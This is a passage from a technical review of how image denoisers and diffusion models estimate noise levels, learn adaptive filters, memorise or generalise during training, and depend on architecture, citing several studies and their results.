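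With 100 independent pixels of this kind, the average squared reading is about 5 at the low noise level and about 40 at the high one. Chance variation in this average is only 0.7 at the low level and 5.7 at the high one, so the two levels are almost impossible to confuse. One term in the sum then has a probability near 1, and the blind denoiser gives practically the same output as one that knows σ.

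### Directions that contain only noise

That calculation relied on knowing the signal's power, which differs from one photograph to the next. A better source of information is the part of the image where there is no signal. Suppose that clean images vary along only k of the d directions in the space of all images. Along each of the other d − k directions, the noisy image contains only noise, with average square σ². The square of a Gaussian amount has variance 2σ⁴, so the average of d − k such squares estimates σ² with a relative error of

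√(2/(d − k)).

For an 80 × 80 image and a small k, this is about √(2/6400), or 1.8 per cent. The relative error of σ itself is half as large.

This assumes that the clean images lie in a flat, known set of directions. Real images form a more complicated set, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues define its intrinsic dimension by counting how many balls of a very small radius are needed to cover it. If the number is N, then k = 1 + log N. They prove that the estimate of the reliability, 1/σ², has an average squared relative error of at most a constant times

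1/d + k²/d².

The first term comes from chance variation in the noise, as in the flat case. The second comes from uncertainty about the signal and exceeds the first when k is greater than √d, which is 80 for these images.

The theorem describes how the error falls as d grows, but it does not say how large the error is for photographs. The radius in the proof is σ_min²/(σ_max√d), which is about 0.000008 with the values the same paper uses to generate faces, σ_min = 0.05 and σ_max = 4. At that scale, a flat set with 100 directions that spans the brightness range from 0 to 1 has an intrinsic dimension of about 1,600, a quarter of the number of pixels. The proof also requires d to exceed k by a large constant factor that the paper does not specify.

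Kadkhodaie and colleagues isolated the effect of the extra directions in a small experiment. They trained one blind network on two-dimensional data and another on the same data padded with 98 zeros, with noise added to all 100 numbers. When they used each network to generate new points by repeated denoising, the first network's points were bunched too closely together, while the second's matched the data. The padding provides 98 more measurements of the noise without adding any information about the signal.

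### Signals that look like noise

Having many pixels does not help a denoiser estimate the noise level if the clean signal can look just like noise. For example, clean images might consist of fine grain, where every pixel is an independent Gaussian value with variance v, and v differs between images. Adding noise of variance σ² gives the pixels a variance of v + σ². If the total is 5, even a million pixels would not show whether the image has strong grain and weak noise (v = 4 and σ² = 1) or weak grain and strong noise (v = 1 and σ² = 4).

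Shen (2026), in *A Statistical Theory for Blind Denoising*, derives a limit on how accurate any estimate from one noisy sample can be. In the worst case, even a method that knows the exact distribution of clean signals cannot improve on the rate 1/d + k²/d² by more than logarithmic factors. The bound of Kadkhodaie and colleagues is therefore almost as good as possible.

Shen also proves that the noise level can be estimated without low intrinsic dimension. The signals may vary in every direction if their distribution is strongly log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the density curves downwards everywhere by at least α. This limits the signal's variance to 1/α in each direction. The squared error then has order (1 + 1/α)²/d, and a simple estimator achieves it by subtracting the average power of clean signals from the power of the noisy image. If clean signals have an average power of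 4 per pixel and the noisy image has 5.1, the estimate of σ² is 1.1.

The subtraction can fail for signals with low intrinsic dimension, because their total power may vary widely from one image to the next. The method that works for these signals is to choose the noise level that makes the whole image most probable. So a proof that σ can be estimated does not show which calculation a network performs. Shen's estimators also require the distribution of clean signals as an input, whereas a network has to learn about it from examples.

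Chávez (2026), in *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, relies on total power alone to infer the noise level. Many image generators shrink the image as they add noise, multiplying its power by q and adding noise of variance 1 − q. If clean images have power C per pixel, noisy ones have power qC + 1 − q. With C = 0.25, the noisy image's power falls from 0.925 at q = 0.1 to 0.325 at q = 0.9, so q can be inferred from it. This fails when C = 1, because the power is then 1 at every q.

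Chávez suggests, but does not test, that networks avoid this problem by examining small patches, since a patch of clear sky has much less power than a patch of texture. Directions that contain only noise would also reveal the noise level when C = 1, because their power is 1 − q whatever the rest of the image contains.

### Noise levels outside the training range

If a network learned to estimate σ in a general way, it should also work at noise levels absent from its training. Mohan and colleagues tested this with four convolutional architectures, each in an ordinary and a bias-free version, and with many training ranges. The two versions performed equally well within the training range, but only the ordinary ones failed outside it. For example, when they trained DnCNN on noise levels from 0 to 10 and tested it at 90, the ordinary version left the image very noisy, while the bias-free version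 performed as well as the best denoisers of the time.

The scaling property of bias-free networks, f(ay) = af(y), explains part of this. For a clean image x with noise 90z, it gives

f(x + 90z) = 9 f(x/9 + 10z).

The network therefore treats noise of σ = 90 exactly as it treats noise of σ = 10 on an image with a ninth of the contrast. The training photographs contain many low-contrast regions, such as skies and shadows, so this case is closer to the training data than σ = 90 would be for an ordinary network. That similarity does not guarantee good denoising, however, and Mohan and colleagues say that their observations do not fully explain why the network generalises.

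They also measured b(y), the term from the first section for what the additive constants contribute to an ordinary network's output. It was small at noise levels within the training range but grew very rapidly beyond it, where the networks removed much less noise than the images contained.

To see how a constant could have this effect, suppose a toy denoiser deletes every pattern whose amount is smaller than 30 in size. At σ = 10, only 0.3 per cent of pure-noise amounts exceed that threshold, but at σ = 90, 74 per cent do, so most of the noise gets through. A bias-free network cannot store a fixed threshold such as 30. It could instead compare each amount with a multiple of the average fine-scale fluctuation nearby, which grows with σ, so the rule works at any noise level. Nobody has shown that trained networks use either rule.

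Because of the scaling property, multiplying an image by a constant leaves a bias-free network's Jacobian unchanged, so its filters depend on the noise relative to the contrast, not on σ alone. If a camera setting doubles both the signal and the noise, the filters stay the same. This suits photographs, which can have any exposure, but it would waste information in a task where the signal's absolute size is known.

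Bias-free networks trained on Gaussian noise also removed uniform noise well. When Mohan and colleagues blurred the images as well as adding noise, the networks generalised to new noise levels at a fixed amount of blur, but not to new amounts of blur.

The training target matters too. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their blind networks generalised to noise levels beyond the training range when trained to output the clean image, but not when trained to output the noise. They suggest that a constant output is easier for a network to represent than a copy of the input. At very high noise, the best estimate of the clean image is nearly constant, while the best estimate of the noise is nearly the input itself.

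### What equal performance implies

To find out how much worse a denoiser performs without the noise level σ as an input, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of UNets with 13 million parameters on 80 × 80 photographs of faces and bedrooms. Only one network in each pair received σ, and the two were otherwise identical. Their errors on test images were practically the same at every noise level, and the researchers conclude that the network without σ estimates the noise level almost perfectly.

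*Pivotal Auto-Encoder via Self-Normalizing ReLU* (2024) is less positive about blind training. It proposes an architecture meant to work at all noise levels, and describes blind denoisers as generally worse than networks trained for one specific noise distribution. It also says they tend to favour the average noise level of the training range. The comparison of UNets is narrower, since both networks in a pair had to handle the full range.

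Equal error is also a weak test of how accurately a network estimates σ. Take the single-pixel case again, with signal power 4 and noise variance 1. A denoiser that assumes a noise variance of 1.1 uses a factor of 0.784 instead of 0.8, and its expected squared error rises by only 0.15 per cent. For Gaussian signals of any power, a 10 per cent mistake in σ² raises the error by at most about 0.25 per cent. Because the error changes so little near the best weighting, the blind network could be wrong about the noise variance by several per cent and still match the informed network. Large mistakes are easy to see. When the researchers gave the informed network a σ that was much too low, noise remained in the output, and when σ was much too high, the output was blurred.

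### Image generators without a noise input

Diffusion image generators usually receive the noise level at every denoising step, which is called noise conditioning. Small errors matter more here than in a single denoising because each step starts from the output of the last. In *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the noise input from a range of published methods and retrained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table gives some of the resulting FID scores, where lower is better. Deterministic samplers, unlike random ones, add no new noise between steps.

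| Method | Sampler | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, 100 steps | Deterministic | 3.99 | 40.90 |
| DDIM, 100 steps | Random | 8.07 | 10.85 |
| iDDPM, 500 steps | Random | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| EDM | Deterministic | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| Flow matching, 100 steps | Deterministic | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| uEDM | Deterministic | 2.04 | 2.23 |

Most methods got somewhat worse, flow matching improved with two of its three samplers, and only DDIM with a deterministic sampler failed. Its images still had recognisable shapes but were oversaturated or noisy. Sun and colleagues designed the last method, uEDM, to depend less on the noise input.

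Sun and colleagues argue that the noise level is nearly certain given the noisy image. If there is only one possible clean image and the noise level t is uniformly distributed, the variance of t given the noisy image is about t²/(2d), which for CIFAR-10 means a relative error of 1.3 per cent. This is the flat case from above with no signal directions. A simulation with 15,000 animal photographs also gave sharply peaked probabilities for the noise level. To explain why methods react differently, they derive a bound on how far errors can accumulate over the steps. The bound depends only on the method's formulas and the dataset, so one can compute it without training a network. It is orders of magnitude larger for DDIM than for the other methods.

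*The Geometry of Noise* (Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar, 2026) traces the failure to what the network predicts. The DDIM network outputs the noise rescaled to variance 1, so it must divide by σ. Suppose σ is 0.01 or 0.03 with equal probability. The average of 1/σ is then 66.7, so the network in effect divides by 0.015. If the true value is 0.03, the predicted noise is twice as large as it should be. The sampler then multiplies this error by a factor that grows as 1/σ as the noise approaches zero. In flow matching, the network predicts the difference between noise and image, and the corresponding factor is always 1.

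The paper tests this with points on concentric circles placed in spaces of 2 to 128 dimensions. In 2 dimensions, blind generators failed with both flow matching and noise prediction. In 8 and 32, flow matching produced clean circles while noise prediction left scattered points, and in 128 both worked. On CIFAR-10, a blind noise-predicting model failed after 10,000 training steps. But noise prediction does not always lead to failure, since iDDPM also predicts noise and lost only a moderate amount of quality in Sun and colleagues' experiments. They also found that adding more randomness to DDIM's sampler steadily improved its blind images, and they suspect that independent noise at each step lets errors cancel.

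Telling a generator the noise level can even do harm if the number is wrong. In the informed generators that Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested, a fixed schedule supplied σ at each step, but the images lost noise faster than the schedule assumed. The network therefore received too high a σ and removed detail. Their blind generator avoids this mismatch because it doesn't use a fixed schedule. Its images looked better than those of the informed generator, but they were judged by eye and compared with only one standard method. Most of Sun and colleagues' blind networks, by contrast, followed schedules designed for informed networks.

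### Denoising as descent on an energy

It may seem odd that one fixed function can guide an image from pure noise to a clean photograph, since the right correction depends on σ. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues describe this function by means of an energy, E(y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density of noisy images over all noise levels together. Images that are more typical have lower energy. For noise added without shrinking the image, the gradient of E is the average of (y − f_σ(y))/σ² over the probable noise levels. When σ is nearly certain, this gives

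f(y) − y ≈ −σ²∇E(y).

The denoiser moves the image downhill in energy by the gradient times the noise variance. At σ = 0.1, a typical pixel has a gradient of about 10 and moves by 0.1. At σ = 0.01, the gradient is about 100, but the pixel moves by only 0.01. The corrections therefore shrink to zero near a clean image, even though the energy there falls without limit.

If σ is uncertain, a further term appears, because the step size and the gradient both vary with the noise level. The paper proves that this term vanishes in the high-dimensional case already described and, even in spaces of modest dimension, for images very close to the clean data, where only low noise levels are plausible. Like the averaging formula, this result is about the ideal blind denoiser. A trained network that approximates the ideal function will take similar steps, but it need not contain a number that represents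 σ².

### Looking for an estimate inside the network

The noise level, σ, is easy to estimate from an image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a separate network with only four convolutional layers to do this, and it was almost perfectly accurate, even well beyond its training range. Each unit in its fourth layer can depend on at most 9 × 9 pixels. A patch of that size would determine σ² only to within about 16 per cent, so the network must combine many patches to be accurate. The experiment shows that a small network can learn this calculation, but it does not establish whether a denoiser performs it.

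One can also estimate σ from a denoiser's output. The residual y − f(y) is what the denoiser removed, and its size divided by √d is close to σ. The blind generator uses this number to set how much new noise to add and when to stop. But any good denoiser's residual is about as large as the noise, however the network works inside. For the ideal denoiser, the average squared residual equals the noise power minus the remaining mean squared error. If that error is 5 per cent of the noise power, this estimate of σ is about 2.5 per cent too low.

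Sun and colleagues tried giving the denoiser an explicit estimate of the noise level, σ. In one version, a small network trained to predict σ passed its prediction to the denoiser. In another, they trained both networks together without providing the true σ. Both versions performed about as well as the plain blind network. This fits the idea that the blind network already extracts the information about σ in the image, but it does not show where in the network this happens or whether any group of units represents that information.

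*Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (2021) examines networks that enlarge damaged images without being told the type of damage. It finds that about 1 per cent of the filters are specific to each type, and that these filters can be used to predict which type an image has. This is evidence that the networks contain an internal signal for the type of damage, but it does not show that they contain one for the strength of Gaussian noise.

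The closest case is that of LLaDA and Dream, two language models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps without being told how far they have got. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small networks, called probes, to predict the filled fraction from the internal state of a single token. In LLaDA, the probes explained more than half of the variance in this fraction at every layer.

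A successful probe shows only that information is present, so they also changed that information inside the model. They averaged the internal states at each stage of filling, then replaced the average for the current stage with that for another. Shifting a late layer's state towards the average for a later stage made the model more confident in its predictions, and shifting it towards an earlier one made the model less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence. Changes at an early layer mostly disappeared by the last layers, which suggests that the model computes the signal more than once.

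Text is an easier case because the blanks are visible, so the model only has to count them to judge the noise level. Earlier theory also implies that the ideal guess at a missing word depends on the visible words and not separately on the stage. An image denoiser has to infer the noise level σ from the pixels, and its ideal weighting depends on σ.

No study covered here has located an estimate of σ inside a trained image denoiser or changed one to see whether the filters change too. The method used for text could be applied here by averaging a denoiser's internal activity at each noise level, replacing the average for σ = 10 with the average for σ = 50, and checking whether the filters widen while the input image stays the same. The middle of a UNet may be a poor place to start, since *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) reports that its channels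 are stable over a broad range of noise levels. The estimate may also be spread over many local comparisons, as in the toy rule above, in which case no single set of units would contain it.

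## What a denoiser learns first during training

Researchers examined the denoisers in the last two sections after training had finished. To explain why training produced their filters, we need to know how the filters developed. The mathematics of that development is exact only for linear denoisers, which multiply every noisy image by the same matrix.

### One component at a time

Take a pattern whose amount varies from image to image around zero with variance v, and add noise of variance σ². If a denoiser multiplies the noisy amount by λ, its expected squared error is (1 − λ)²v + λ²σ², which, as in the first section, is smallest at λ* = v/(v + σ²). The slope of this error with respect to λ is

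2(v + σ²)(λ − λ*).

Gradient descent changes λ by −η times this slope, where η is the step size. Each step therefore multiplies the gap between λ and λ* by 1 − 2η(v + σ²). After t small steps,

λ(t) = λ* + (λ(0) − λ*) exp(−2η(v + σ²)t).

The factor approaches the ideal shrinkage factor at a rate proportional to v + σ². The table gives the results for σ² = 1 and η = 0.01.

| Variance v | Final factor | Steps to halve the gap | After 20 steps, starting from 0 | After 20 steps, starting from 1 |
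|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 17 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 34 | 0.003 | 0.67 |

The strongest component has 400 times the variance of the weakest, but the denoiser learns it only five times as fast because the noise contributes to the learning speed of every component. The starting point also matters. A denoiser that starts at zero already treats the weakest component almost correctly, while one that starts by copying its input still lets through two thirds of that component after 20 steps, and nearly all of it is noise.

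At σ² = 0.01 the noise contributes little, and the denoiser learns the strongest component 200 times as fast as the weakest. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) derive the same formula for whole images, using the eigenvectors of the images' covariance matrix as the components. They then calculate what an image generator would produce at each stage of training if it used such a denoiser at every noise level. A component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to reach its correct strength in the generated images. Fine details usually have low variance, so stopping training early could leave letter strokes or finger joints wrong.

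### Two layers and local filters

In a two-layer version, the denoiser applies a matrix and then its transpose, so the factor on a component is the square of one parameter, λ = p². Gradient descent on p gives

dλ/dt = 8ηvλ(1 − λ/λ*).

A small factor now grows exponentially, then levels off at the same λ* as before. Its early doubling time, ln 2/(8ηv), does not depend on the noise. For variances of 4, 1 and 0.01, the doubling times are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 400, compared with 1 : 2.5 : 5 for the gap-halving times in the one-layer model. Adding a layer therefore leaves the final denoiser unchanged but makes the components' learning times differ much more. The formula assumes that the parameters start out aligned with the components.

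Wang and Pehlevan also solve the equations for linear convolutions. If the filter is as wide as the signal, the components are sine waves. The network learns each one at a rate proportional to its variance plus σ², as before, but N times faster for a signal of N pixels, because the same parameters act at every position.

With a narrower filter, the covariance of small patches determines how the filter learns. Each of its few parameters affects many sine waves at once, so the filter can no longer learn each wave separately. In simulations, narrower filters weakened the tendency to learn high-variance components first and in some cases reversed it.

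### What nonlinear networks do

To test the theory, Wang and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks and, at many points in training, measured the variance along each component of the samples the networks generated. The first networks were fully connected, so every unit could use every pixel. On artificial Gaussian data with 256 dimensions, the learning time was proportional to 1/v^1.08, close to the predicted 1/v.

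On 32 × 32 photographs of faces, the exponent was 0.48 for components whose variance had to grow and 0.35 for those whose variance had to shrink. With an exponent of 0.48, a component with a tenth of the variance takes three times as long to learn, rather than ten times. The outlines of faces appeared before the details, and the order was similar for three other image collections.

A convolutional UNet behaved differently. Its early samples had no facial outline, only small patches that were each coherent. The components that had to grow all did so at about the same time, and those that had to shrink did so together later. The exponent was therefore close to zero.

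Wang and Pehlevan suggest that local filters tie many components together, as in the narrow linear convolution. Networks with 4 channels (separate filter outputs in a layer) learned more slowly and in a clearer order than networks with 128, whatever their depth. Since most image denoisers are wide convolutional networks, "coarse structure first, details later" is a poor description of how they learn.

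### Average reliability and adaptation

A more basic limitation of the linear theory is that a linear denoiser cannot adapt its weighting to each image. Suppose a pattern has an amount of +4 or −4 in a quarter of images and is absent from the rest. Its variance is 4, so with σ² = 1 a linear denoiser learns a factor of 0.8 and applies it to every image. In images without the pattern, this leaves a mean squared error of 0.64, all of it from noise. The oracle from the first section would use a factor of 0.94 when the pattern is present and zero when it is absent, which reduces the mean squared error over all images from 0.8 to 0.24.

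A linear denoiser cannot learn this difference, however long it trains. Its average squared error depends only on the mean and covariance of the images, so the training signal is the same as for Gaussian data in which the pattern always varies with variance 4. The denoiser therefore learns how reliable each component is on average. The theory explains how it learns the correct average, but cannot explain how a nonlinear network learns to adjust its weighting to each image.

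Adaptation matters less when the noise is strong. At σ = 20, a noisy reading contains almost no information about whether the pattern is present, so using one factor for all images is close to the best possible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) similarly finds that a linear denoiser approximates fully trained networks well at high noise.

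At low noise, the ideal denoiser for a mixture of Gaussians approximates the networks better than the ideal denoiser for the training images does. The mixture's denoiser averages several linear denoisers, one for each Gaussian, and weights each by the probability that the noisy image came from that Gaussian, so its filter changes with the input.

Networks may learn a fixed filter first and make it adaptive later. Wang and Pehlevan found that a single local linear filter approximates their UNet well early in training. But they mainly measured the average variance of generated samples, and this average cannot show when the filter starts to depend on the image.

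### Memorising is also adaptive

A nonlinear network can adapt to its input and still learn the wrong function. Consider the denoiser with the lowest possible error on n training images x₁, …, xₙ. By the averaging rule for an ideal denoiser, it outputs

f(y) = Σ pᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−|y − xᵢ|²/2σ²).

Suppose two training images of 1,024 pixels typically differ by 0.2 per pixel, and the input is the first image with noise of σ = 0.1. The squared distance between the images is about 41, so the second image is less probable than the first by a factor of roughly e^2,000. The denoiser returns an exact copy of the first image. It uses the noisy input only to select a training image, so small changes in the input have no effect and its Jacobian is practically zero.

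A linear denoiser treats every input alike, so it cannot memorise in this way, but it can still learn the wrong averages. With 1,000 training images of 6,400 pixels, there are at least 5,401 directions in which the images do not vary. The learned factor goes to zero in those directions, even if other images vary in them.

*Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses the effects of such mismatches between the training set and the full population. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) also studies linear models, but only after they have been fitted. It lists the course of training and non-Gaussian data as topics for further work.

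### From separate memories to one function

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested how much data a nonlinear denoiser needs to stop memorising. They trained pairs of UNets on non-overlapping sets of face images, varying the size of each set from 1 to 100,000. They then had both networks in each pair generate an image from the same starting noise.

| Images per network | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Nearly copies of each network's own training images |
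| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, with distortions in some regions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical for the two networks, and unlike images in either training set |

With 100,000 images, the denoising errors on training and test images also matched at every noise level. The comparison between networks is a stronger test than the matching errors, since two networks could have the same average error and still produce different images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues repeated the network comparison with photographs of bedrooms and with a second convolutional architecture.

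Networks with the same architecture and training procedure can make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not prove that the function they share is correct. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation only as independence from the particular training set. The superfluous harmonic patterns in the disk experiment are an example of a mistake that more data will not necessarily remove. The experiment also compares finished networks, so it does not show how a network's behaviour changes during training.

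### When memorisation begins

The same network can generalise first and memorise later. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained UNets on sets of 128 to 32,768 small grey-scale faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

A network with 4 million parameters reached its best image quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. At these rates, best quality and the start of memorisation coincide for a dataset of about 330 images. With a larger dataset, one can stop training between these two points and get good images that are not copies.

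Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the network's width, from 1 to 16 million parameters. Wider networks reached both stages sooner by the same factor, so the dataset size at which the stages coincide stayed about the same. If the dataset exceeds a second, larger size, which depends on the network, the network lacks the capacity to memorise it however long it trains.

One explanation for the delay in memorisation is the shape of the function that the network has to learn. The ideal denoiser for the whole population is smooth, and networks tend to learn smooth functions first. Memorising requires sharp changes around individual training images. In the mathematical description given by *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), the correction that leads back to a training image at low noise is confined to a small region around that image, where it grows linearly with distance. A larger dataset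 has more of these regions, which may help explain why it takes longer to memorise.

To derive the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which the first layer's parameters are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer. The equations are linear in the trained parameters, and each combination of features is learned at its own rate, as in the linear denoiser. If there are many more features than training images, and many more images than pixels, the combinations fall into a fast group and a slow group. Learning the fast group reduces both the training and the test error, and the time this takes does not depend on the number of images. Learning the slow group fits the network to the particular training set, and takes time proportional to the number of images.

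The theory explains why memorisation happens late, but its generalising stage is too simple to explain adaptation. The data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, so the correct denoiser multiplies every image by the same number.

### Dataset size, batches and step size

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* tests these results on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. It varies the dataset from 2,048 to 16,384 images and the network from 3 million to 201 million parameters, and defines the onset of memorisation as the point where training and test error start to diverge.

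| Change | Onset of memorisation | Best image quality before onset |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion to their number | Better |
| Larger network | Earlier | Better |
| Larger batches (more images per step) | Earlier, in inverse proportion to batch size | Worse |
| Larger step size | Later than proportional scaling predicts | Better |

A larger network memorises sooner but also generates better images before it does. To predict how well a network generalises, we therefore need to know how it was trained and when training stopped, as well as how its capacity compares with the amount of data.

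The batch result is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Bonnaire and colleagues. If the number of training steps before memorisation is proportional to the number of images and inversely proportional to the batch size, memorisation always begins after the same number of passes through the data. But when Bonnaire and colleagues trained with the whole dataset in every batch, so that each step was one full pass, larger datasets still delayed memorisation in proportion to their size. The CIFAR-10 batches had at most 128 images, and the two groups used different optimisers for their main experiments, so the rule for small batches may not extend to full ones.

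Image quality did not always improve steadily before memorisation either. In a representative CIFAR-10 run, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, while the training error stayed low. One possible explanation was that the network learns to remove strong noise before weak noise, as the linear theory would suggest. But separating the errors by noise level showed no meaningful pattern, and the temporary rise in distance did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

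According to the paper, the linear delay largely explains why large models do not memorise, and research should now focus on what networks learn before memorisation. This is the important period for adaptive weighting, because the filters that follow edges in new images must develop then.

### Nearly fixed and changing features

Training can mainly adjust how a network combines its features (the patterns its hidden units respond to), or it can change the features too. In the random-feature model of Bonnaire and colleagues, the features do not change at all. An ordinary network comes close to this if it is very wide and trains by plain gradient descent with small steps, because no single parameter then has to move far.

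Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters*, compared the two kinds of training on an unusual denoising task. They trained a network to reproduce a single noisy image and stopped before it reproduced the noise. The network's input was either that same image or unrelated random noise.

If the features stay nearly fixed, each training step changes the output z by

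z ← z + ηΘ(y − z),

where y is the noisy target and Θ is a matrix that the architecture and input determine before training begins. Each entry of Θ measures the similarity between two patches of the input. If the output starts near zero and ηΘ has an eigenvalue of 0.1 for some pattern, the network has reproduced 65 per cent of that pattern after 10 steps. At an eigenvalue of 0.001, it has reproduced 1 per cent. Stopping early therefore shrinks the patterns with small eigenvalues, which ideally contain mostly noise.

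When the input is random noise, however, the similarities between its patches contain no information about the photograph, so the fixed-feature theory predicts poor results. Tachella and colleagues tested this with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a common optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The table gives the average quality on nine colour images in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the squared error falls to a tenth.

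| Network | Input | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional | Random noise | 15.2 | 19.6 |
| Plain convolutional | Noisy image | 27.5 | 27.4 |
| UNet | Random noise | 16.5 | 28.3 |
| UNet | Noisy image | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| Autoencoder | Random noise | 15.0 | 29.2 |
| Autoencoder | Noisy image | 26.8 | 29.3 |

With random input, gradient descent failed as predicted, while Adam worked well in the UNet and the autoencoder. Tachella and colleagues attribute this to Adam changing the hidden layers more, which allowed information from the target image to enter the similarity matrix during training. With the noisy image as input, even fixed features worked. For the plain convolutional network, computing the filter from the formula without training gave 28.3 decibels, better than training with either optimiser.

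So features that stay fixed during training can still produce a filter that depends on the image, if the similarities come from the image itself. The hand-built filters in the first section adapt in the same way. The experiment shows that the features must change when the input contains no information about the image, but an ordinary denoiser always receives the noisy image.

It is also unclear how far the comparison applies to networks trained on many images. Tachella and colleagues had to retrain a network for every photograph, whereas a trained denoiser adapts to new photographs without changing its parameters. The failure of gradient descent does not carry over directly to such networks, because Bonnaire and colleagues generated good images of faces with a closely related method, gradient descent on small batches with momentum.

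### Jacobians at different stages of training

The most direct way to see adaptive filters develop would be to compute the Jacobian for the same noisy images throughout training. Two 2026 studies do part of this, mainly to detect memorisation. In *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026), the gap between the two largest eigenvalues at medium noise levels grew as the network memorised more. At low noise, the gap closed again.

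The formula for a memorising denoiser suggests why. If the noise leaves two training images equally probable, the output can vary only along the difference between them. The Jacobian then has a single large eigenvalue, equal to their squared distance divided by 4σ², which is about 10 for the two images above at σ = 1. When the noise is weak enough that one image can be identified, that eigenvalue falls to zero.

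*Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tracks a related number, the divergence of the score, as networks train on faces and on artificial data. The score is (f(y) − y)/σ², so for an image of N pixels its divergence is (Σλₖ − N)/σ², where λₖ are the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian. While the networks generalised, the normalised divergence changed little between checkpoints (saved stages of training). Once they memorised, it became strongly negative at low noise and continued to fall. This is consistent with the denoiser letting through less and less of its input because it has already identified the training image.

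Both studies track the size of the Jacobian's response but not the patterns it responds to. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* shows eigenvectors for one image at several stages of training, and they become sharper and more varied. But these are example pictures from a transformer trained with the extra objective that strengthens its response. No study covered here measures how much the eigenvectors change during training or how well they match the image's contours at each stage, so it remains unknown when a denoiser's filters begin to follow edges, or whether harmonic patterns appear before the network can fit them to an image.

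## Whether the adaptive filters come from the architecture or the data

Image denoisers learn filters that are local, often oscillate, and change with the image. Researchers disagree about whether these properties come from the network architecture or the images. On the architectural view, convolutions supply the oscillating patterns and rectifiers fit them to each image's contours. On the data view, correlations between pixels make local filters the best choice, so any sufficiently flexible network would learn them. Another explanation is that a trained network is a smoothed version of the memorising denoiser, and that the smoothing follows the structure of the data. Most of the evidence concerns why the filters oscillate and are local, and much less concerns why they change from one image to the next.

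### Waves from convolution

A convolution without rectifiers has sine waves as eigenvectors, whatever its filter. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020) built an early version of the architectural argument on this fact in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*. Like Tachella and colleagues, they trained a network on a single noisy image and stopped early. Their network was a convolutional generator, which produces an image from a fixed random input.

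Their theory covers a generator with one fixed convolution followed by rectifiers. They prove that gradient descent fits each sine wave in the image almost independently. After t steps, the share of wave k still missing from the output is about

(1 − ηsₖ²)ᵗ,

where η is the step size and sₖ depends on the convolution's filter. Common filters give slow waves the largest sₖ, so the network fits these first. If a clean signal of 300 values contains only the 20 slowest waves, stopping at the right time leaves about 20/300, or a fifteenth, of the noise power, up to a constant factor.

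The proof shows how convolution can favour waves, but these waves run across the whole signal and are the same for every image. Its Jacobian is taken with respect to the parameters, not the input, so it describes how a network learns one image, not how a trained denoiser filters a new one. The effect also depends on fixed filters. In the experiments, a conventional generator with trainable filters fitted an image only slightly faster than it fitted pure noise, and in very large networks the difference vanished. The superfluous waves in the disk experiment are therefore better evidence of a bias in ordinary denoisers, whose filters are trainable.

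### Transformers without harmonic patterns

If a denoiser needed harmonic patterns to handle new images, a network without convolutions would have to learn them or fail. An, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024), using a diffusion transformer, a denoiser built from attention layers. They treated each pixel of a 32 × 32 image as a token and compared the transformer with a UNet that used the same amount of computation. The UNet trained on 100,000 images had harmonic eigenvectors, but the transformer's were sparse and looked random whether it had trained on 10 images or 100,000.

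The transformer nevertheless generalised at least as well, so harmonic eigenvectors are not necessary for generalisation. An and colleagues measured, in decibels, how much better each network denoised its training images than test images. The gap was small for both networks with 100,000 training images, and with 1,000 or 10,000 it was smaller for the transformer than for the other network.

The comparison also shows that the patterns in a Jacobian can reflect the architecture in ways that hardly affect the denoising error, which is a weakness of local linear analysis. With 100,000 images, the UNet and the transformer denoised almost equally well, but their Jacobians' eigenvectors looked quite different. The covariance formula implies that the ideal denoiser's Jacobian depends only on the images and the noise, so two networks that had both learned the ideal function would have the same eigenvectors.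 At least one of these networks must therefore have an inaccurate Jacobian despite its accurate outputs.

An and colleagues then examined the attention maps, which record how strongly each output token draws on each input token. In a transformer trained on 10 images, outputs at every position drew on much the same combination of inputs. With 100,000 images, each output drew mainly on nearby pixels. To test whether this locality mattered, they restricted attention in some of the 12 layers to a square window around each pixel. Windows from 3 × 3 to 13 × 13 in the first six layers reduced the gap between training and test images on all six datasets, for two network sizes and three training set sizes.

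A smaller gap could also mean that the network denoises its training images less well. As a second check, the table gives the smaller network's FID, which measures the quality of generated images (lower is better).

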